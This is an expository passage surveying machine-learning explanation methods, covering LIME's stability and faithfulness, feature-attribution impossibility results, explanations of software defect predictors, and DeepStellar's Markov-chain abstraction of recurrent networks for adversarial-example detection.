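| Placeholder | a marker for an unknown word, then "bad film" |
| Averaging over replacements | "very bad film", "rather bad film" and so on, with the results averaged |

ContextCite deletes the tokens, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a placeholder as an alternative. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* describes LIME for text as using a placeholder. The eli5 library deletes words by default but lets developers substitute a placeholder to keep the text the same length. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) takes the third approach. It keeps the removed token's position but allows any token in the vocabulary to fill it, and uses the model's own next-token probabilities to calculate how likely the response would then be.

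Deleting a word can leave the text ungrammatical, and a placeholder may be rare in the training data, so part of the measured effect may come from the unusual input. Averaging over replacement words avoids both problems but requires a judgement about which replacements are likely. In the worked example, the weight of 0.7 for "not" is the difference between the model's outputs for "not bad film" and "bad film". The weight could be different if "not bad film" were compared with an average over "very bad film", "rather bad film" and other replacements.

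## How well LIME-style explanations hold up, in general and in software engineering

*Which LIME should I trust?* reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025. Many later researchers asked whether LIME always gives the same explanation for the same prediction, whether the explanation matches the model, and whether it helps the person reading it. Software engineering is a useful place to look for answers because its researchers have used LIME for years to explain predictions about bugs.

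### Stability

LIME alters the input at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give the same features different weights. Suppose a bank uses LIME to explain why its model refused a loan. The first run gives income as the main reason and the second gives debt, although neither the model nor the application has changed, so the bank doesn't know what to tell the applicant. Explanations can also differ because of a small change in the input, a different way of altering it, or a change in the model. *Which LIME should I trust?* points out that someone who sees only the two explanations cannot tell which of these caused the difference, and may wrongly lose confidence in the model.

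Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME would compute if there were no sampling noise. They studied the version for tables of numbers, which first divides the range of each feature into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the data. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from that bin. For each feature, the surrogate receives only a 1 if the sampled value is in the same bin as the original, or a 0 if it is not. A weight for income therefore refers to a statement such as "income is between 30,000 and 45,000", and does not directly measure how the prediction changes as income rises.

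For a linear model, in which feature *j* has the coefficient *a<sub>j</sub>*, their formula for LIME's average weight β<sub>*j*</sub> can be rearranged as

$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}).$$

Here *m*<sub>in</sub> is the kernel-weighted average value of the feature over samples in the original's bin, and *m*<sub>out</sub> is the same average over the other samples. If the model ignores a feature, *a<sub>j</sub>* = 0 and the feature gets an average weight of 0, which is a point in LIME's favour. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the weights from an actual run approach these averages as the number of samples *n* grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the noise, so a developer can reduce this kind of instability by running the model on more samples.

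More samples do not help when the two averages coincide. Take a feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whose third bin runs from 0 to about 0.67, and an input with the value 0.6. The model's coefficient is 1, so raising the feature always raises the output. The formula gives these weights:

| Kernel width | LIME's average weight for the feature |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.88 | 0 |
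| 2 | 0.29 |

With the narrow kernel, most of the samples outside the bin that count lie above it, so *m*<sub>out</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>in</sub> and the weight is negative. With the wide kernel, more of them lie below the bin and the weight is positive. At a width in between, the weight is zero and the feature vanishes from the explanation although the model uses it, a problem Garreau and von Luxburg warn about. They measure distance between feature values, while LIME's software by default counts how many features have changed bins, so these exact numbers do not apply to the software. They also found that the surrogate's error generally stays above zero even for a linear model, because the surrogate's inputs show only whether each value is inside a bin, which is not enough to reproduce a slope.

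Several variants of LIME are designed to make its output more repeatable. S-LIME adds samples until a statistical test indicates that another run would select the same features. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances repeatability against fit. *GLIME* (2023) draws samples near the input, whereas LIME draws them widely and then gives most of them little weight. These are improvements, but repeatability is a weak test of an explanation, because fixing the seed of the random number generator would make every run of LIME identical without making the explanation more accurate. The developer also still has to decide how large a neighbourhood the explanation should describe.

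Retraining a model can change its explanations in a way that no sampling method can prevent. Suppose a model predicts bugs from the number of lines and the number of statements in a file, which are almost perfectly correlated. It can be equally accurate using either, so a model trained this month may rely on lines and one trained next month may rely on statements. Researchers call the existence of equally good models that work differently the Rashomon property. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking changes when the model changes, a stable ranking stays the same, and a complete ranking always puts one of the two features ahead of the other.

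The core proof is four lines long, and its authors checked it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models. In the same paper, the verified formula for one family of tree-based models needed an empirical correction. If two features carry nearly the same information, an explanation should report them as a group, because their order may depend only on which training run produced the model.

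### Faithfulness

LIME explains a model using its outputs on altered inputs, many of which could never occur. If it changes each feature of a source file independently, it may run the model on a file with ten lines and forty functions. The model wasn't trained on such files, so its output may have little to do with how it treats real ones. LIME fits the surrogate to that output along with the others, and the resulting weights don't show this. Someone who wants to mislead an auditor can also build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on.

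One defence of LIME is that the model really does give the answers LIME records, even when the inputs are strange. An engineer who wants to know how a model handles corrupted data should test it on such inputs. But a developer who asks why the model flagged a particular file needs to know how it treats similar files. Explanations are more likely to reflect that behaviour faithfully if the samples resemble real data, which requires real data and a way of generating more.

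Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues note that black-box techniques are not guaranteed to produce consistent explanations, so practitioners may draw different conclusions depending on which one they use. Some disagreement is expected, because LIME describes how the output varies among altered versions of an input, while SHAP divides up the difference between the output and an average over other data. Both explanations can be correct and still rank the features differently.

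LIME's explanations can also resemble those of Integrated Gradients, a white-box method that starts from a reference input, such as a black image, and moves gradually to the real one, adding up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed that for smooth models, LIME's weight for a patch resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* showed that LIME behaves sensibly for linear models and simple decision trees. It also showed that LIME is linear in the model, meaning that if a model's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, its LIME weights are the sums of theirs. These results show that LIME computes something meaningful in simple cases, but they don't establish how well it does on the large models for which people most want explanations.

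### What the impossibility theorems cover

Testing whether an explanation is right requires a question whose answer can be checked. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used two. The first, algorithmic recourse, is whether a loan applicant should raise or lower a particular feature to get a better score. The second, about spurious features, is whether slightly changing something that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray, changes the output. Anyone can check the answers by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a person who saw only the attribution could do better than guessing.

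Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the scores φ<sub>*j*</sub> for an input *x* add up to the model's output minus its average over a set of baseline inputs *X*:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. LIME is not covered, since its weights need not add up to any particular value. Simple gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly, are not covered either.

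A model with a single feature shows why completeness can mislead. Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone, an applicant scores 0.6, and the average score is also 0.6. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The attribution would be zero whether a little more income would raise the applicant's score steeply, lower it, or leave it unchanged. It only compares the applicant's score with the average, so it doesn't show what the applicant wants to know, which is how a raise would change the score.

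Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same problem arises with any number of features. A user of attributions has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with a feature near *x* or that it falls. Specificity is the worst-case probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for turning its scores into a decision,

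$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. The proof keeps a model's behaviour near *x* fixed and changes the model elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even though one rises near *x* and the other falls. The theorem requires some baseline data outside the neighbourhood of *x* and a class of models flexible enough to include such functions. Moderately large neural networks are flexible enough.

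Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether these failures occur outside the worst cases, since training on real data might not produce such awkward models. They first considered a very simple family, *f*(*x*) = *ax<sup>n</sup>* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the attribution at *x* = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then ran experiments on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting points, and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied each feature over a small range and recorded the output.

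SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on almost every task. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though in many cases they also failed to beat chance. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image result is weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it, because the experiment used single pixels as features, where LIME ordinarily uses patches, and fitted the surrogate to 100 samples. In one of the datasets, each image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so 100 samples could not have separated their effects.

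LIME's absence from the theorems is no guarantee of reliability either. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a result by Han and colleagues that for any attribution method based on altering inputs, there is some neighbourhood in which the attribution does not match the model. Their own advice is to decide on the question first and then put it to the model directly. For one feature, they give a test that never raises a false alarm and that detects a real effect after *n* runs of the model with probability

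$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

where δ is the range over which the feature varies, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and *L* limits how fast the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1, five runs detect the effect with a probability of about 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Direct testing is therefore the better choice for a narrow question about a few features, while LIME remains a cheap way to find out which features deserve such a test.

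### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation is of little use if its reader misunderstands it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools to look for common problems in a model and its data, then surveyed 197 more. The tools were SHAP and an additive model that graphs each feature's contribution, similar to the one that exposed the asthma problem in the pneumonia data. Many participants trusted the tools too much and used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, although they built models for a living. The study did not test LIME, but LIME presents its results in similar charts.

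The snow in the husky experiment was an easy cue to spot. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases. They planted artificial signals in image datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and examined three kinds of explanation: scores for parts of the image, scores for human concepts, and lists of influential training examples. None was effective when the user did not know in advance which signal to look for, and the problem was worst for signals that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. The scores for image parts also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted signal when it did not.

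These findings are compatible with the husky result. An explanation made of image patches can show where a signal is without showing what it is. If the signal is blur in a patch of grass, the highlighted patch still looks like grass, and a viewer has no reason to suspect the blur.

For several years, researchers mostly used LIME as a baseline for new methods. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) reviewed work on black-box explanations. Six of the ten papers that evaluated a new method compared it with LIME, but only three papers surveyed or interviewed people. Dieber and Kirrane therefore tested the usability of LIME's charts for tabular data with participants who had never used LIME, and assessed LIME against an international usability standard.

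*Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from mythos to diagnostics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more limited role for explanation methods, comparing them to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart-rate monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm, but neither shows a patient's overall health. On this view, researchers should name a specific task a method helps with, such as finding out whether an image classifier uses one object to detect another, instead of claiming that it helps with "debugging" or "trust". They should then test the method on that task with the people who would use it. By this standard, LIME would be a potential diagnostic for visible, nameable cues, where the 2016 experiments support it, and unproven for most other purposes.

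### Explaining defect predictions

Software teams rarely have time to review every file with equal care. A defect-prediction model helps them choose where to look by estimating which files are likely to contain bugs. To build one, developers go through past versions of a program and record facts about each file, such as its length, its complexity, how often it changed and how many people worked on it. They label each file by whether someone later found a bug in it, then train a classifier on these records. Just-in-time defect prediction instead scores each commit, a set of changes that a developer submits together.

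LIME can help a reviewer decide where to look, which a score alone cannot. If the model gives a payment module a 0.8 probability of being defective, LIME might report that the module's many recent changes raised the score and its short length lowered it. The reviewer could then start with the recent changes. However, LIME explains the prediction, and the bug may lie elsewhere. A model that has learned that frequently changed files tend to have bugs would also give a high score to a file that developers changed often only to correct spelling in its comments. Changing a file less often also wouldn't remove an existing bug.

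Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Model-Agnostic Techniques for Defect Prediction Models*, tested this use of LIME on 32 datasets from nine open-source systems. They compared standard LIME, a version with automatically tuned settings, and another attribution method, BreakDown. The features that explained individual predictions mostly overlapped with those that mattered to the model overall but did not match them exactly, which is a reason to explain files one by one. The explanations were reliable when the researchers regenerated them, and each took less than a minute.

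Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy report a separate survey of 50 practitioners in *Practitioners' Perceptions of the Goals and Visual Explanations of Defect Prediction Models* (2021). Between 82% and 84% considered the goals of defect prediction useful, and LIME was the most popular of several ways to see why a model had flagged a particular file. The survey measured opinions and did not test whether developers found more bugs, or found them sooner, with LIME than without it.

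Other researchers soon questioned the reliability result. Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, used the same data but varied the type of classifier, the sampling of the training data and the prediction scenario. LIME and BreakDown gave inconsistent explanations of the same file across these settings. The inconsistency is not necessarily a fault in LIME, because different classifiers can reach the same prediction for different reasons, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. Either way, the stated reasons a developer sees for reviewing a file can change after routine retraining, even if the file has not.

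Explanations that change when the model does not would be stronger evidence against these tools. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes how Awal and Roy tested for such changes in 2024. They generated explanations for 500 cases, 100 times each, and compared how the features ranked from run to run. They used a statistical test to check whether two runs differed and a second measure to determine by how much. This design isolates the randomness of the explanation method, which a comparison between models cannot do.

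Researchers have also adapted LIME to software data. Randomly altered commits may look nothing like real ones. According to Cao and colleagues, Pornprasit and others instead generate artificial neighbours from the characteristics of actual defect-introducing commits and fit a rule-based surrogate. Its rules can combine conditions, such as a large change by a developer new to the file. Wattanakriengkrai and others apply LIME to the words and symbols in a file that the model classifies as defective, and use the riskiest ones to point reviewers to particular lines. Developers can check this output more easily than a list of file statistics, because they can read the line and see whether it contains a bug.

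Sometimes the simplest remedy is to avoid the complex model. Cao and colleagues cite evidence from 2018 that complex models do not always outperform simple ones in software engineering. They also describe a decision tree that predicts whether developers will have to reopen a closed bug. One branch predicts this if the bug took more than 13.9 days to fix and its last status was "Resolved Fixed". A project manager can read that rule directly, without a surrogate that might misrepresent it. Zheng and others also had the option of a simpler model. They used LIME to find the five most important features of a commit-level model and reached 96% of its original accuracy with those five alone.

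### Models of code

Defect predictors usually work from a few dozen numbers per file, but newer models take the code itself as input, which makes them harder to explain. A function may contain hundreds of tokens, and deleting one at random often leaves code that doesn't compile. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients, a white-box method, relies on intermediate steps between an empty input and the real one, but there is no natural halfway point between an empty token and a word of code.

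Researchers have responded with ways of altering code that keep it meaningful:

- **Reduction** removes parts of a program for as long as the prediction stays the same. What remains is a small fragment that still triggers the model's answer. The technique comes from debugging, where programmers use it to shrink a failing input to its essentials.
- **Plausible replacement** hides a token and has a language model suggest something else that could stand there. If a small replacement changes the prediction, it shows the developer both what the model relied on and how to change its answer.

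Both approaches, which appear in Cao and colleagues' review, produce statements that a developer can check by running the model again. LIME's weights lack this advantage because they summarise many runs and do not correspond to any single test.

Cao and colleagues report that studies of code-generating language models have repeatedly found a mismatch between the parts of a prompt that matter to the model and the parts that matter to programmers. An explanation showing that a model ignored the sentence a programmer considered most important may still be accurate, because the model may work differently from a person. Agreement with human judgement makes an explanation more convincing but is not evidence that it is correct.

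The newest studies examine language models that write and review code, rather than classifiers. Methods from 2025, such as the Shapley-based scoring of prompts in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, still alter the input and compare the outputs, so the choice of alteration matters as much as it did for LIME. Developers are also now more likely to receive explanations that a model has written about itself, like those in the 2026 code-review experiment by Gao and colleagues. These are harder to check than LIME's explanations because they have no sampling noise to measure and no surrogate model whose fit can be scored.

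### How researchers evaluate explanations in software engineering

*A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues, 2023) found only 24 relevant papers among 869 search results. Of these, 68% dealt with software maintenance, and defect prediction was the most common task. Most of the papers explained older, simpler kinds of model, and LIME was among the most widely used methods. The field had no standard measures for judging an explanation.

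The later review by Cao and colleagues covers 108 papers from 2012 to 2024 on 23 tasks. Defect prediction was still the largest, with 19 papers, followed by the detection of security vulnerabilities with 14. Ready-made tools such as LIME and SHAP were the most common choice:

| Source of the explanation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Ready-made tools such as LIME and SHAP | about 34% |
| Models simple enough to read directly | about 23% |
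| Added expert knowledge, such as a database of known vulnerabilities | about 20% |
| Attention weights inside the model | about 10% |
| Methods built for one task or type of model | about 13% |

The popularity of ready-made tools is better evidence of their convenience than of their quality. About 60% of the papers did not compare their method with any alternative, and the rest seldom made the same comparisons. Eight of the 14 papers on vulnerability detection used at least two competing methods, but only two papers had any of these in common. About 28.7% of the papers created their own test data, much of which is not public. These gaps make it difficult to tell whether a method from 2024 explains defects better than LIME did in 2020.

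Few papers tested stability or faithfulness in a way that others could reuse. Cao and colleagues counted more than 30 different measures among the papers that measured results numerically. Their list of the main measures includes only three papers that tested whether repeated explanations agree, and two that tested whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. About 32% of all the papers relied only on anecdotal examples or a user study.

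Evidence from working developers is scarcer still. Only two of the 108 papers were case studies of how practitioners in companies adopted such tools. More papers asked practitioners for their opinion. Cao and colleagues describe expert judgement as the most common form of evaluation, but warn that it is subjective and varies between experts. They recommend introducing explanation tools gradually into developers' daily work and observing how people use them. Such a trial could measure whether developers with explanations find more real bugs and dismiss false alarms faster.

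## DeepStellar: describing a recurrent network as a Markov chain

Unlike LIME, DeepStellar examines what happens inside a model while it processes an input. It was presented at a software engineering conference in 2019 and applies to recurrent networks, which produce a new hidden state after each element they read. DeepStellar records these states, groups similar ones together, and describes the network by how often it moves from one group to another.

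### How a recurrent network reads a sequence

Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar*, write a recurrent network as one function *f* that the network applies at every step:

$$(s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i), \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the next element of the input, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the hidden state before the network reads it, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the output at that step. Suppose a recurrent classifier reads the review "not bad film". It starts with *s*<sub>0</sub>, a vector of zeros, and reads "not", which gives *s*<sub>1</sub>. The next state, *s*<sub>2</sub>, depends on both *s*<sub>1</sub> and the word "bad", so "bad" can have a different effect here than at the start of a review. The network can therefore represent the combination of "not" and "bad", which LIME's linear surrogate could not. After the network reads "film", an output layer turns the last hidden state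 into a score. The sequence of states from *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s*<sub>3</sub> is the trace of this review.

Most recurrent networks used in practice are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) or gated recurrent units (GRUs). Both have extra components that control how much of the old state to keep, which makes them easier to train on long sequences.

Engineers already had methods for analysing feed-forward networks, in which data pass once through a fixed series of layers. One way to reuse these methods is to unroll the recurrent network by copying *f* once for each element of the input and treating the copies as layers. A forty-word review then produces a forty-layer network. But comparing what layer 5 does on two different inputs makes less sense in an unrolled network than in a feed-forward one, where each layer has a fixed role. Layer 5 of the unrolled network processes the fifth word,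 which might be "bad" in one review and "the" in another. Long inputs such as audio recordings also produce networks too deep to analyse with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Earlier work: extracting exact rules

Researchers had been trying since the 1990s to convert recurrent networks into finite automata. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a fixed rule that determines the next state from the current state and the symbol it reads. It accepts or rejects a string depending on the state it ends in. For example, an automaton that accepts any string of 0s and 1s without "000" needs four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, and the fourth is for strings that already contain "000". If a network behaved exactly like this automaton, a person could work out the network's rule by reading the automaton.

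*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes how Omlin and Giles extracted automata from recurrent networks in 1996. They divided every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, treated each resulting cell as a state of the automaton, and explored which cells the network could reach. Their networks had eight hidden values, but with 50, splitting each dimension in two already gives 2<sup>50</sup> cells, about a quadrillion. When Weiss and colleagues tried this method on their own networks, it could not extract a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states.

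Their own method starts with a tiny automaton and corrects it. A learning algorithm called L* has the network classify selected strings and builds the smallest automaton that fits the results. The method then compares this automaton with a coarse grouping of the network's hidden states. If the two classify a string differently, the method runs the network on that string. If the automaton was wrong, L* uses the string to improve it, and if the grouping was too coarse, the method splits a group in two. Every state in the final automaton therefore corresponds to a difference in how the network treats some inputs.

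For each of seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also tested it on an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, which had scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. But the method never produced a usable automaton for this network. The last automaton it generated had 134 states and was barely better than guessing on the training strings, probably because the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton.

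Exact extraction therefore works best on networks that have learned a simple rule over a small alphabet. A speech recogniser receives continuous sound and returns a sentence, so its input is not drawn from a short list of symbols and its output is not a single decision to accept or reject. Du and colleagues measured how the network usually moves through its hidden states instead of trying to extract an exact rule.

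### Building the chain

DeepStellar first runs the trained network on its training data and records the trace of every input. A hidden state may have thousands of dimensions, so the next step is to shorten it by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the recorded states differ most. If **v**<sub>*d*</sub> is the *d*-th of these directions and *s̄* is the average recorded state, then the new coordinates of a state *s* are

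$$z_d = \mathbf{v}_d \cdot (s - \bar{s}), \qquad d = 1, \dots, k.$$

DeepStellar keeps only the first *k* coordinates. It then cuts each axis into *m* intervals of equal length. If the recorded states run from *lb<sub>d</sub>* to *ub<sub>d</sub>* along axis *d*, interval number *j* is

$$e_j^d = \left[\, lb_d + j\,\frac{ub_d - lb_d}{m},\;\; lb_d + (j+1)\,\frac{ub_d - lb_d}{m} \right], \qquad j = 0, \dots, m-1.$$

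For example, if an axis runs from −4 to 6 and *m* is 5, each interval has length 2, and a state at 1.3 falls in the interval from 0 to 2. Together, the intervals divide the space into *m<sup>k</sup>* cells. All concrete states in the same cell form one abstract state, which Du and colleagues write as *ŝ*.

Grouping the states also groups the transitions between them. If several traces step from somewhere in cell *ŝ* to somewhere in cell *ŝ′*, these steps become a single abstract transition. Its probability is its share of all recorded steps that leave *ŝ*:

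$$\Pr(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \frac{\bigl|\{(s, s') : s \in \hat{s},\; s' \in \hat{s}'\}\bigr|}{\bigl|\{(s, \cdot) : s \in \hat{s}\}\bigr|}.$$

Du and colleagues illustrate this with three short traces that pass through four abstract states, *ŝ*<sub>0</sub> to *ŝ*<sub>3</sub>. Every step from *ŝ*<sub>0</sub> leads to *ŝ*<sub>1</sub>, so that transition has probability 1. The steps from *ŝ*<sub>1</sub> are split equally among *ŝ*<sub>0</sub>, *ŝ*<sub>2</sub>, *ŝ*<sub>3</sub> and another point inside *ŝ*<sub>1</sub> itself, so each of these transitions has probability 1/4.

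The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The network itself is deterministic, so the same state and input always lead to the same next state. The chain is probabilistic because it leaves out the input and treats all the states in a cell as one.

### Measuring how similar two traces are

With the chain in place, an engineer can compare how the network processed two inputs, even if they differ in length. Let *Ŝ<sub>x</sub>* be the set of abstract states that input *x* visits and *δ̂<sub>x</sub>* the set of abstract transitions it uses. DeepStellar has one similarity measure for states and one for transitions:

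$$\text{STSim}(x, y) = \frac{|\hat{S}_x \cap \hat{S}_y|}{|\hat{S}_x \cup \hat{S}_y|}, \qquad \text{TTSim}(x, y) = \frac{|\hat{\delta}_x \cap \hat{\delta}_y|}{|\hat{\delta}_x \cup \hat{\delta}_y|}.$$

State similarity and transition similarity are each calculated by dividing the number of items the two traces share by the number that appear in either. Both range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Suppose one input follows the path 1-2-3-5 and another follows 1-2-4-5. They share three of five distinct states (1, 2 and 5), so their state similarity is 0.6. They share only one of five distinct transitions, from 1 to 2, so their transition similarity is 0.2.

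Transition similarity is the stricter measure here because a single different state changes the transitions both into and out of it. State similarity also ignores order, so the paths 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 have a state similarity of 1 but a transition similarity of 0. For recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", whose traces diverge towards the end, Du and colleagues report a state similarity of 0.71 and a transition similarity of 0.64.

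Neither measure uses the chain's probabilities, so a transition that occurred once in training counts as much as one that occurred a million times. Du and colleagues also built five coverage criteria on the chain to measure how much of a network's behaviour a set of tests exercises, and only some of these criteria use frequencies.

### The 2019 experiments

Du and colleagues tested DeepStellar on two versions of Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech and on two small networks that classify handwritten digits. The larger DeepSpeech model had about 123 million parameters and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. The digit networks had 128-dimensional hidden states and classified more than 98% of test images correctly. The researchers built the Markov chains for the speech models from 193,284 recordings and those for the digit networks from 60,000 images, using 13 combinations of *k* and *m* for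 each network.

They first tested whether similar traces go with similar outputs. For each recogniser, they made 10,000 slightly altered recordings from 100 correctly transcribed ones by changing the speed or volume, filtering the sound or adding noise. They then measured how similar each altered recording's trace was to the original's and how many words had changed in the transcript. Recordings with more similar traces tended to have fewer changed words. The strongest rank correlations were −0.54 for the older recogniser and −0.62 for the newer one, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. For the digit networks, altered images that the network still classified correctly had traces significantly closer to the original's than adversarial images did. Trace similarity therefore contains information about the output, but correlations of this size leave much of the variation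 unexplained.

The second use was to detect adversarial examples. Suppose someone adds faint noise to a recording so that DeepSpeech transcribes it as a command the speaker never gave. DeepStellar converts the transcript back to speech with a text-to-speech program and compares the trace of this clean recording with the trace of the suspect one. If the speaker said those words, the traces should be similar. For images of digits, DeepStellar compares the input's trace with the traces of 50 training images of the predicted digit and averages the similarity. A simple classifier, trained on the similarity scores of known adversarial and ordinary inputs, then decides whether the input is adversarial.

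Du and colleagues made 11 adversarial versions of each of 100 recordings, one per command, which took about 12 days on four graphics processors. They trained the detector on eight of the commands and tested it on the other three. Software incompatibilities prevented them from attacking the newer recogniser, so they tested detection on only three of the four networks.

The table shows results for the older recogniser at five of the 13 settings, using state similarity.

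| *k* | *m* | Abstract states | Abstract transitions | Correlation with change in transcript | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 26 | 187 | −0.25 | 49.78% |
| 3 | 10 | 595 | 13,643 | −0.39 | 89.26% |
| 3 | 80 | 183,724 | 18,408,782 | −0.23 | 50.00% |
| 6 | 10 | 65,550 | 2,567,944 | −0.54 | 75.82% |
| 6 | 40 | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 | −0.06 | 50.00% |

Detection was no better than chance when the number of abstract states was very small or very large. With 26 states, almost any two recordings probably pass through many of the same ones, so an adversarial recording looks as similar to its reference as an ordinary recording does. With millions of states, even two recordings of the same sentence may share hardly any, so every pair looks different. At the finest setting, the chain has only about 2.4 transitions per state, so it is close to a list of the recorded traces.

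The best setting also depends on the network and the task. For speech, the highest AUROC was 89.26%, at *k* = 3 and *m* = 10, but the strongest correlation with the transcript came at *k* = 6. For the LSTM digit network, the highest AUROC was 96.63%, against the FGSM attack, at *k* = 3 and *m* = 80, a setting where detection for speech was no better than chance. Du and colleagues give no rule for choosing *k* and *m* in advance, so a developer would have to try several settings on data with known adversarial examples.

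The paper calls these AUROC values accuracy, but AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks recordings. Accuracy also depends on the alarm threshold the developer chooses and on how common attacks are. If only one recording in 10,000 is adversarial, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

Other features of the design make the figures optimistic. The 89.26% is the best of 26 results for speech, one for each setting and similarity measure, and a developer who had to choose a setting beforehand could do worse. The adversarial recordings for training and testing came from the same 100 originals. The attacks were designed to fool only the recogniser, but an attacker who knew about the detector could also try to imitate the trace of the reference recording. The size of the digit experiment is uncertain, because the main paper gives 9,000 adversarial images per attack,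 while *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a short companion paper by Du, Xie and colleagues with the same AUROC values, gives 5,000.

### What the chain explains

A Markov chain of 595 states is far easier to handle than a network with 123 million parameters, but it does not explain the network in the way LIME is meant to. Its abstract states are boxes in a space of principal components and have no meaning to a person. If the detector flags a recording, a developer learns that the network processed it differently from a clean recording of the same words, but not which sound caused the difference or how the network interpreted that sound. The developer would need to do further work to make sense of a list of visited states, whereas LIME's list of words from message headers was enough to reveal the fault in the newsgroup classifier.

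It is also hard to tell how faithfully the chain represents the network. DeepStellar's chain contains states and transition probabilities but no outputs, so we can't check it as we can LIME's surrogate, which predicts the model's output. The only evidence is indirect, such as the correlation with transcripts. PCA may also introduce error, because it keeps the directions in which hidden states vary most, and the output may depend on a direction in which they vary little. Two states that lead to different answers could then end up in the same cell.

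Du and colleagues describe the chain as an over-approximation of the observed behaviour, meaning that it allows every recorded trace and others. If one input goes through cells A, B and C, and another goes through D, B and E, the chain also allows A, B, E, with a probability of 1/2 for the last step. The network may never do this, because the first input may reach a part of cell B from which no word leads to E. An engineer who finds a dangerous path in the chain still has to find an input that produces it.

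The chain covers only what the network did on the training data. A new input can reach a cell that no training input visited, so an engineer cannot prove a network safe by showing that the chain contains no dangerous path.

These limits matter less for the uses Du and colleagues intended. A detector or a measure of test coverage must tell behaviours apart consistently, and the cells make this possible even though they have no names. Later researchers changed the abstraction to answer more specific questions.

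### Marble: which words are easiest to attack

The companion paper on DeepStellar proposed labelling each transition with the input that triggers it, and the same six researchers did this in their next system, *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020). Marble was designed to measure how easily a small change to one element of an input changes the network's output. It estimates the probability that the output stays the same after a random change, whereas the usual definition of robustness gives only a yes or no.

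Let μ(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>i</sub>′*) be the probability of replacing the element *x<sub>i</sub>* with *x<sub>i</sub>′*, for example a word with one of its synonyms. The robustness at position *i* is the total probability of the replacements that leave the output unchanged *t* steps later:

$$\gamma^t(x, i) = \sum_{x_i' \,:\, y_{i+t}\ \text{unchanged}} \mu(x_i, x_i').$$

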